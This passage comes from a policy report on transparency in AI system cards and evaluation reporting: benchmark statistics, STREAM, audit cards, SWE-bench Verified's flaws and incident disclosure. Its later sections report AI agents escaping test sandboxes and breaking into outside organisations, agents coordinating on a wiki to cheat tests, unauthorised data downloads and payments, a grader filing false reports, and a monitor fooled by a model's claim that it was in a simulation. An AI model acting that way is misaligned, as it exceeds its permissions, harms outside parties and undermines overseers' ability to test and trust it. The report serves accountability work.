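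*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly argues that California's early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. This is a forecast, and less than a year of practice cannot confirm it. Some of the report's authors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the system from inside both the companies and the state government, though not all of them are disinterested. Ziosi and colleagues also note that governments that act too early may entrench poor rules, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to collect that evidence, and expect other laws to follow it.

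OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI may have wanted to disclose more, but only if its rivals had to do the same, or it may have been embarrassed by the hack and expected tougher rules regardless of what it said.

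## What evaluation results leave out about how the tests were run

California requires large developers to summarise the results of their risk assessments but lets them decide how much detail to give. Developers already had a customary way to report results, a table with a row for each benchmark, a column for each model and one score in each cell. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.) Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, trace the same habit through leaderboards and model cards, which reduce each result to a model, a benchmark name and a score. An invented example looks like this:

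| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 60% | 68% |
| Software repair | 81% | 75% |

Model B seems better at laboratory work and Model A better at software. But readers don't know how many questions each test had, how many times the developer ran it, what help the models received or which safeguards were switched on. They can't compare the scores with a human expert's, and they don't know which score would have led the developer to delay the release. They also can't check for evaluation awareness.

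Even the name of a benchmark can be ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues trace GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and find that it measures accuracy on one part of a version called MATH-500. If another model's score covers all of MATH, the two scores come from different tests.

### Sixty per cent of fifty questions

Suppose the laboratory test has 50 questions, of which Model A answers 30 correctly and Model B 34. The 50 questions are a sample of all the troubleshooting questions the testers could have asked, and a different sample would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason:

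standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Model A's standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so Model A's interval runs from roughly 46 to 74 per cent, which includes Model B's score of 68 per cent.

The 8-point gap between the models has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so it doesn't clearly show that one model is better. With 500 questions, the standard error would shrink to about 3 points, and the same gap would be convincing. If both models answered the same 50 questions, comparing their answers question by question might reveal a clear difference without so many questions, but readers would need the individual answers.

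The interval also matters for safety decisions about a single model. If a developer had planned to add protections at 70 per cent, Model A's score of 60 would not rule out a true ability above that threshold. Running the same 50 questions again would average out randomness in the model's answers but would not make up for having so few questions.

### Attempts, tools and safeguards

A score also depends on elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what companies disclosed about these methods and finds three ways of counting success in OpenAI's card for its o3 model. For cyberattack puzzles, OpenAI reported whether any of 12 attempts succeeded. For tests of whether a model could improve AI systems, it often counted a single attempt. For multiple-choice questions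 on biological risks, it scored the model's most common answer across 32 attempts.

These choices can change a result greatly. A model that solves a puzzle on one attempt in five scores 20 per cent with a single attempt, but with 12 attempts its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 per cent. Both figures are correct, and the second may be the better guide to what a patient attacker could do. OpenAI labelled its methods, so readers could take them into account. The institute found no mention of such choices in the cards for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4.

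Safeguards cause a similar problem. A model that refuses to answer questions about dangerous viruses will do badly on a virology test, whether or not it knows the answers. Someone who finds a way around the refusals may get much better answers than the score suggested. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore tested "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safety measures. A low score for such a version is better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

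Some companies published no scores for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had reported no dangerous capability evaluations for the models it examined. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks but gave no figures.

### STREAM's six groups of questions

The most detailed attempt to fix these omissions is STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published the first version in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and frontier AI companies. It applies to benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

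1. **Threat relevance.** What danger does the test concern, which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and what does a typical question look like?
2. **Test construction and grading.** How many questions are there, in what format, and who wrote and checked the answers?
3. **Elicitation.** Which version of the model did the developer test, with which safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits?
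4. **Performance.** What were the average or best scores, how uncertain are they, and how many times did the developer run the test?
5. **Baseline.** How well did human experts do, and under what conditions? If nobody tested them, why not?
6. **Interpretation.** What did the developer conclude, what evidence would have changed its mind, and how long did its safety team have to consider the results before launch?

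A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it meets only a specified minimum, and otherwise nothing. Under elicitation, for example, the minimum is a list of the methods used. For full credit, the developer must describe them in detail, including limits on the model's time or the length of its answers. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so no single test has to meet all 28.

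McCaslin and colleagues also wrote a three-page fill-in-the-blank template. Developers first give the details that apply across tests, such as the model version and usual elicitation methods, then complete a shorter set of entries for each test. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer has to repeat experts' scores even if the benchmark's creators have published them elsewhere.

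STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for a poor test by describing it honestly. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to give outsiders enough information to find the flaws themselves, in a field where experts still disagree about how to interpret results. They compare STREAM to reporting standards in other fields, including medicine's CONSORT guidelines, and warn against using STREAM grades to decide whether a model is safe.

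They also tried to keep the work manageable, and when they wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were often enough. To see whether different readers would give similar grades, they had five people score two real reports with a draft of the standard, and then clarified the wording.

### The virology test in OpenAI's o3 report

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM did. The researchers had helped write the standard, so they had an interest in showing that companies needed it, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

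The biosecurity organisation SecureBio created one of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The table compares one question from each STREAM group with what OpenAI reported about o3.

| STREAM group | Question | OpenAI's report on o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Is there a sample question? | No |
| Test construction | What is the answer format? | Multiple choice, with one correct answer |
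| Elicitation | Are the methods described in full? | No, though some details appear |
| Performance | Is there a labelled confidence interval? | No |
| Baseline | Are there human scores? | Yes |
| Interpretation | Which results would have changed the conclusion? | Not stated concretely |

OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test that asked them to choose one answer to each question. SecureBio later tested both models with a harder format, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35. The easier format may have hidden o3's improvement from readers of OpenAI's results, because both models had got about as far as they could on it.

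OpenAI disclosed the format it used, but it could hardly have warned readers that this differed from SecureBio's recommended format, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report. Better reporting would have helped a virologist suspect the problem, but somebody still had to run the harder test to confirm it.

Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could not see how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the chart, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini had. This favored the model, so the new chart also needed a note about test conditions to be fair.

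Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers could not tell whether the test required a model to recall facts or to plan a series of steps. With so few questions, a score near 50% would have a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more tests in the three reports. No report met the other seven, which included sample questions and full details of elicitation. The best result for any single test was 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's card had more than 120 pages, so lack of space doesn't explain what it left out. Each company could have improved its report considerably by copying what the others already did.

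McCaslin and colleagues expected STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. As of early December 2026, no such extension seems to have appeared, and no frontier developer seems to have announced that it follows the standard. Some reporting has improved without STREAM. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025, updated that November) describes a system card that gave the software environment, attack tools, baselines and scoring measures for its cyber tests.

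The slow uptake is weak evidence for lock-in, because a company could fill in STREAM's template for its next model without waiting for anyone else and still print its usual table. Time pressure is a more likely obstacle, since McCaslin and colleagues note that safety teams often finish their tests shortly before a commercial launch. Companies may also prefer to withhold details that critics could use against them.

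### Details that could help an attacker

A developer can reasonably withhold some details because they are dangerous to publish. A sample question about modifying a virus might contain useful instructions, and a full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards could help other people do the same.

STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of the public report without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body. The developer can also black out part of a sample question. One of the standard's invented examples hides the name of the virus and the steps of the procedure, but readers can still see that the question asks for a detailed laboratory plan and is about average in difficulty for the test.

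This is a good answer for a few of the criteria. Most of the others don't need it, because an attacker learns nothing useful from how many questions a test had, how wide a confidence interval was or how many days the safety team had to think. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may also regard their elicitation methods as commercially valuable, and an outside body could check those privately too.

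The solution depends on how thoroughly the outside body can check. Its statement that the elicitation "followed best practice" is weak evidence if it had only two days to check or could see only what the developer chose to show. Readers therefore also need to know how much time and access the outside body had.

### Audit cards and other new formats

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for reporting how an evaluation was run. An audit card would state who carried out the evaluation, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It would also justify the choices made and state assumptions and limitations throughout. An audit card could be a section of an existing system card, so a company could keep its current format.

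Suppose two outside teams both report that a model cannot plan a cyberattack. One had three months with a version that never refused, and the other had three days with the public product. Their results would look identical in a table, but an audit card would show the differences in time and access that make the first result much stronger evidence.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 points. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on stating their limitations (1.30) and what the evaluation covered (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and the selection and payment of evaluators (0.15). The scale is coarse, but an average of 0.15 out of 2 shows that the reports contained little about how evaluators were chosen and paid. Four documents from Google DeepMind averaged between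 0.56 and 1.44, so practice was inconsistent even within one company.

Official guidance was not much better on these points. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only two called for disclosure about the evaluators' access and resources. The researchers acknowledge that writing an audit card takes time that a small team might use for testing, and that readers cannot easily check whether the card is true.

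Several other proposals followed. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) suggests a short summary meant to make results easier to reproduce and understand, and to show who is accountable for them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government department, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series with EU, French and Singaporean bodies. It asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and document their methods. As with datasets, there are now many sensible formats, and none is clearly the standard.

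Reuel and colleagues tried to avoid giving developers another form to fill in. Their software collects published results, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and shows readers which details are missing. It can flag, for example, that two scores for one model came from different settings.

The researchers examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the maximum output length and the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. Only 1.8 per cent of combinations of model and benchmark had results from more than one party. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in about half of the cases.

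For the 180 combinations reported by both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6 per cent of them on average. This probably exaggerates the difference in openness, because the system imports data from testing programs that can record settings automatically, and it may miss a setting that a developer mentioned in the text of a long card.

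The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the live version of the tool, covers a larger collection and gives a lower figure of 78 per cent of results missing at least one setting. The two collections differ, so this isn't evidence that companies have become more open. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that the underlying database has grown to about 230,000 results. This kind of software can reorganise what developers have published but cannot recover settings nobody recorded.

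### A benchmark that outlived its usefulness

Keeping the same benchmarks lets developers track progress, but it has a drawback, as the history of SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI released this set of 500 programming tasks in August 2024. In each task, a model tries to fix a real problem in one of 12 open-source projects, and automatic tests check the repair. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark became a standard measure in announcements of frontier models.

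In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI examined the 27.6 per cent of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems and answers during training. OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark and suggested a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

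At least 0.276 × 0.594, or about 16 per cent, of the problems in the whole set are faulty. If their tests rejected every correct repair that differed from the expected one, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might score only about 84 per cent. The leading models were already close to that. A rise from 81 to 85 per cent might then have come from better programming or better memory of the answers, and readers could not tell which from a table of scores.

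The flaws also affected safety assessments. According to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to assess whether o3 could help improve AI systems, and Anthropic used a subset of its hard problems for Claude Opus 4. Faulty tests make a model look less capable than it is, and in such an assessment underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. The hard problems may also have been faulty more often than the rest, since OpenAI found the faults among problems that models often failed.

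The use of SWE-bench Verified looks like a mild case of path dependence. The benchmark was useful at first, and each new score gave the next developer another reason to report one. But the lock-in was short, because the company that released the benchmark recommended another after only 18 months. The research group Epoch AI offers a compromise on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, where it keeps the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI also notes that it runs only 484 of the 500 problems and that it substantially upgraded its testing software in February 2026. Without those notes, a reader might mistake a change in the software for progress by the models.

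### Right once and right every time

Even a sound benchmark can be misleading if it reports only an average. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times on 18 models. They then calculated how often a model would answer correctly on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

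| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The top five models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on single tries but averaged about 86 per cent when they had to be right on every try. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and more than 29 points behind on the second. A company choosing a model to process thousands of invoices unattended would probably care more about the second measure.

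Readers cannot calculate the second column from the first. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread randomly over all its answers, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70 per cent of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because it nearly always got a given question either right every time or wrong every time. Asking each question once would therefore reveal most of its weak points. GPT-6 Luna was less predictable. It answered 85 per cent of questions correctly at least once in four tries, but only 61 per cent correctly on all four.

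Test conditions affected the scores here too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 35 per cent of families at low effort and 68 per cent at its highest setting. Claude Opus 5.5 lost more than 4 points because Kelly and colleagues counted its refusals of some harmless questions as failures. They reported the effort settings, confidence intervals and refusals along with the scores, so a results table can evidently include this information.

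Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the exact percentages should not be taken as everyday error rates. On the original questions kept for the final test, individual volunteers were right 90.8 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try. The researchers did not measure how often a person would get all 16 right, so the most important column has no human baseline.

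## What a document tied to public release leaves out

Test scores also go out of date. Developers usually test a new version of a model before launch, publish a card around launch day, and then start work on the next version. Anthropic introduced its Claude 4 card as covering "a wide range of pre-deployment safety tests", which would fit most system cards. Much of a model's life falls outside such a document:

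- training and early testing, unless the developer thinks they matter for the finished version
- internal deployment, which may begin before the launch and continue after it
- models that the company never releases, since without a launch there is no card
- updates after launch that leave the model's name unchanged
- incidents that happen or come to light later, and whatever the company did to fix them

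Updates are easy to miss in a product with many parts. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI concentrated on two of the product's models and left evaluations of the others to an appendix. If, a month later, the company had retrained the router that chose among the models, more questions might have gone to a weaker model with no change to the card. Some failures also appear only once many people use a model. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Sheahan (2026) accepts that laboratory tests cannot find all of these in advance.

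In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents that make it possible to check how much the timing of cards matters.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that several of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. In 141,006 test runs, it found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

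In September Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic regularly runs tests of this kind before releasing a model. Three of the cases involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, so a launch card could have described each break-in if anyone had noticed it in time. The remaining case involved an internal research model, which had no public launch and so no card of its own.

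Anthropic has put other incidents in its cards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, took 24 incidents from public documents for its list of *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's system cards, including seven from the card for Opus 4.7. The company was evidently willing to publish embarrassing events in that card, but it didn't find the Opus 4.7 break-in until July.

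Anthropic also learned more about its released models by investigating the incidents. Its cards had reported milder forms of the same behaviour, but its checks before release had not led it to expect anything this serious. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says these rates are probably too high, because the software running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour. A customer who had chosen Mythos 5 after reading its launch card would probably still want to see the comparison.

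Before launch, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that employees found more usable, although it did slightly worse on tests of whether it behaved as intended. The company now thinks leaving out some of the safety training was a mistake. A launch card could have recorded the choice and the test results, but not this judgment, which Anthropic reached only after later experiments.

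### OpenAI's nineteen cases

The break-in at Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental model, according to *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a bulletin from ThaiCERT, Thailand's cybersecurity response team. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not realise what their models had done until Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. No card written before that disclosure could have mentioned the break-in. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the models had reached more outside services than it first reported.

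OpenAI handled another incident differently. For about two months, a group of its agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki to exchange advice on cheating in tests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by the agents, and that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters wrote about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees to keep quiet. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says it refused to answer.

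In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained that the wiki case resembled others it had already shared, and added that it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such incidents. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six more cases. (Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions.) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June. One agent had downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, and another had made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

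The table lists where the public learned of some of the main incidents and whether a card could have included them.

| Event | Where the public learned of it | Could a card have contained it? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's July and September reports | Yes, if Anthropic had found them before launch |
| Break-in by an internal research model | Anthropic's July report | Only in another model's card |
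| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Only in a card or update written after July |
| Agents on the German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters, then OpenAI | Yes, in any card written once OpenAI knew |
| Cryptocurrency payment on 26 June | OpenAI's disclosure page | Only in a card written after OpenAI discovered it in September |
| Attempt by an automated grader to file false reports on 6 October | OpenAI's disclosure page | Awkwardly, since the model was doing internal work |

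In most of these cases, extra headings in the template would not have helped, because the company did not know about the event when it wrote the card. The wiki is the clearest exception, because OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about it for weeks and the company could have published an account without waiting for a launch.

Outsiders also found problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, some on American government websites. In one, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the older model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. A card published at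 Haiku 4.5's launch could not have included an incident that happened months later.

### Events below the legal threshold

Incident-reporting laws do not always cover what a launch document misses. According to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law mainly concerns catastrophic risk, and the models had reached only a limited amount of private data. Scott Wiener, the law's author, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

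European rules go further because they apply even without a launch. Under the code of practice that OpenAI signed, a company has five days from when it becomes aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the reports go to officials, not the public, and that the wiki case fits neither category cleanly. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

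Under both sets of rules, what gets reported depends mainly on the harm done. This makes sense for an emergency service but suits safety research less well. Thousands of posts on a dormant wiki may hurt hardly anyone, yet they are useful evidence that agents will cooperate to cheat.

### Models at work inside the company

A developer's staff may use a model to write software, run experiments or grade other models before customers can use it. A card published at launch comes too late to warn anyone about this internal use, and a model that stays inside the company may never get a card.

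OpenAI's disclosures give some idea of what can happen during training and internal deployment. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that some models in training exchanged requests and answers through one of the company's software repositories, although OpenAI had meant to keep the training environments separate. OpenAI has also paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards and described the episode publicly, for which Mowshowitz praised it. Outsiders learned about both incidents because the company chose to disclose them.

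OpenAI's latest system cards cover internal deployment, but a section written for a launch can include only what the company knows by then. Employees may later use the model for new tasks and give it wider access. The public cannot read the summaries that California receives, so it has no regular account of what models do inside the companies that develop them, even though such a model may be able to affect the training of its successors.

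### Cards that change with the product

In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, which would record what a system was optimising for, the assumptions behind that choice and what happened after deployment. Developers would update the report whenever any of these changed, for as long as the system was in use. A video service, for example, might record that it had switched from maximising clicks to maximising viewing time, and later add that people were watching more but also complaining more. Gilbert and colleagues had in mind systems that change through feedback from their users, which a card for a finished model is poorly suited to describing. No frontier developer seems to have made Reward Reports its standard document.

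*Blueprints of Trust*, by a team at the software company Red Hat, proposes giving each AI safety hazard a number, as security researchers do for publicly known software flaws. The numbers for software flaws, called CVEs, let customers check whether their version includes the repair. For AI, a system card with a version history would list the hazards that have been fixed.

In the worked example, a health chatbot gives dangerous advice when users mention celebrity wellness trends. The developer numbers the hazard ASH-2025-0142, strengthens the filter for medical questions and changes the chatbot's instructions. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card, with the date, the hazard number and the parts it changed. The entry for version 1.2 records a change made for speed and states that it affected no safety components. A hospital still using version 1.2 could see at once that its version lacked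 the repair.

The team expected engineers to complain about the extra work, so they designed the card for software to fill in. The programs that build a product would copy in version numbers, test results and safeguard settings. A company could also block any release whose card listed a hazard but not what had been done about it. The developer would publish the general nature of a hazard but share the exact method of exploiting it only with trusted people, to avoid helping attackers.

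This would work well for updates and known faults. It would have helped Anthropic less, because nobody had noticed the break-ins and software can copy only what someone has recorded. There is also no central body to number the hazards. The Red Hat team would let each company assign its own numbers for now, but admits this could produce overlapping entries and confusion.

A simpler fix is for the developer to leave the original card as it is and publish an addendum describing what has changed. Anthropic has used addenda for new reasoning and coding abilities, and OpenAI's October document on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna serves much the same purpose. Addenda take little work and preserve the original record, but readers who find only the first document may not know about the addendum. The developer also decides which changes deserve one, so an unannounced update can go undocumented.

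### Risk reports and incident pages

A company can also report on its models without tying the report to a launch. Anthropic (2025) tried this in a pilot risk report on its summer 2025 models. It argued that they did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models themselves that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Such a report can cover several models at once, including ones that only employees use.

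Anthropic was still writing risk reports in 2026, and its August report described a system for monitoring its models' actions. In September it tested part of that system on three of the break-ins and found that the monitor would probably have missed the most serious one. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model had written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The monitor was mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage, but anyone relying on the August report would need to know about this weakness. Periodic reports also go out of date, but each new one gives the company a chance to correct the last.

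Incident pages are faster than documents tied to a public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already covered incidents and model reports in separate sections. Under the process OpenAI announced in September, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and safety staff then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI says it will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases will take longer, especially if they involve other organisations, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leaders.

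These deadlines would shorten only part of the delay. OpenAI didn't discover the 26 June cryptocurrency payment until September, so even if it had published within six days of the discovery, the public would have learned of the payment more than two months after it was made. The right of appeal may also be weak in the cases that matter most, because executives may be the ones who want silence, as employees said they were in the wiki case.

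An outside investigator could help with both problems if it had enough access. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine the incident. According to Nolan, OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days in its offices. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have to protect their relationship with the company because their access depends on it. Anthropic later gave METR at least eight weeks to investigate its four cases, provided transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information. This arrangement was much better, but it still required Anthropic's agreement.

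Incident reporting may also become self-reinforcing, as system cards did; in Arthur's terms, its *r* may be positive. Anthropic says it began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and it encouraged other companies to do the same. Meta soon reported a similar case involving the same testing contractor. Each admission probably makes the next less damaging, because a company looks less unusual when its competitors have had the same trouble.

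### The case for reporting at launch

There are good reasons to tie a document to launch, which is when many people are first exposed to the model and customers have to decide whether to use it. A launch is also public, so journalists and regulators can easily notice a missing report, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders can't easily tell that an incident report is missing, because they would first have to know about the incident. Learning about the German wiki incident took independent researchers, Reuters and employees who were willing to talk.

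Continuous reporting is also more expensive. In Anthropic's wider search, software picked out 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for Claude to review. A small developer might struggle to pay for a similar search. But writing up the few serious incidents costs much less than looking for them, and a company whose agents can break into other organisations should be looking anyway.

Reporting incidents quickly also has a drawback, since early conclusions may need revision. In July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It then corrected two details of the September report. The affected organisations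 were still better off hearing in July, when they could begin repairs, than waiting for a fully accurate account. A preliminary notice followed by a dated correction seems a reasonable compromise.

The objections support keeping the launch card but not relying on it alone. They also don't suggest that companies are locked in to it. OpenAI published its first six reports under the new framework in September and had 19 cases on its page a month later. It kept publishing system cards and didn't have to wait for its competitors to change their formats.

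## What cards leave out about model behaviour and surrounding systems

Someone who hands work to an AI agent needs to know what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what the system around it will allow. A model with more dangerous abilities can behave better in a particular test, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. In another test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would stray beyond the target it had authorised. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI tested Sol without its production safeguards, so customers can't tell from the 48 per cent how often the finished product would have strayed.

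The 2018 model card headings for metrics, test data and results were designed for models such as smile detectors, which only label photos and so have no tendencies separate from their abilities. These headings still suit any test of ability with checkable answers. They suit tendencies less well, because what a model tends to do depends on the situation the testers put it in, and people may disagree about the right response. The 2018 format also has no heading for the permissions and filters in the surrounding system.

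A customer who sees results only for the model, without the company's filters, may choose the wrong product. Suppose one company's agent tries to overstep its instructions in 2 per cent of tasks, and the company's filters stop 90 per cent of those attempts. The customer would then experience overstepping in 0.2 per cent of tasks. A rival's agent tries to overstep in only 0.5 per cent of tasks, but its filters stop just 20 per cent of the attempts, which leaves 0.4 per cent. The customer would therefore experience overstepping twice as often with the rival's product, even though the rate for its model alone is a quarter of the first company's.

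Companies introduced system cards to describe whole products, but many of their scores still describe the model alone. OpenAI ran its main content-safety tests for Astra without system-level safeguards, which is a sensible way to check that the model behaves well even if a filter fails. OpenAI also chose deliberately hard cases and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Readers can learn from these tests whether Astra handles hard cases better than Sol, but not how often users will encounter failures.

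### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

A simple calculation shows what this could do to a reassuring result. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations is below

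1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 clean tests the limit is about 3 per cent. If the testers exclude 41 in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, the limit rises only to about 5 per cent. More seriously, the model may also have recognised some of the remaining 59 as tests without writing so, and no formula can correct for that.

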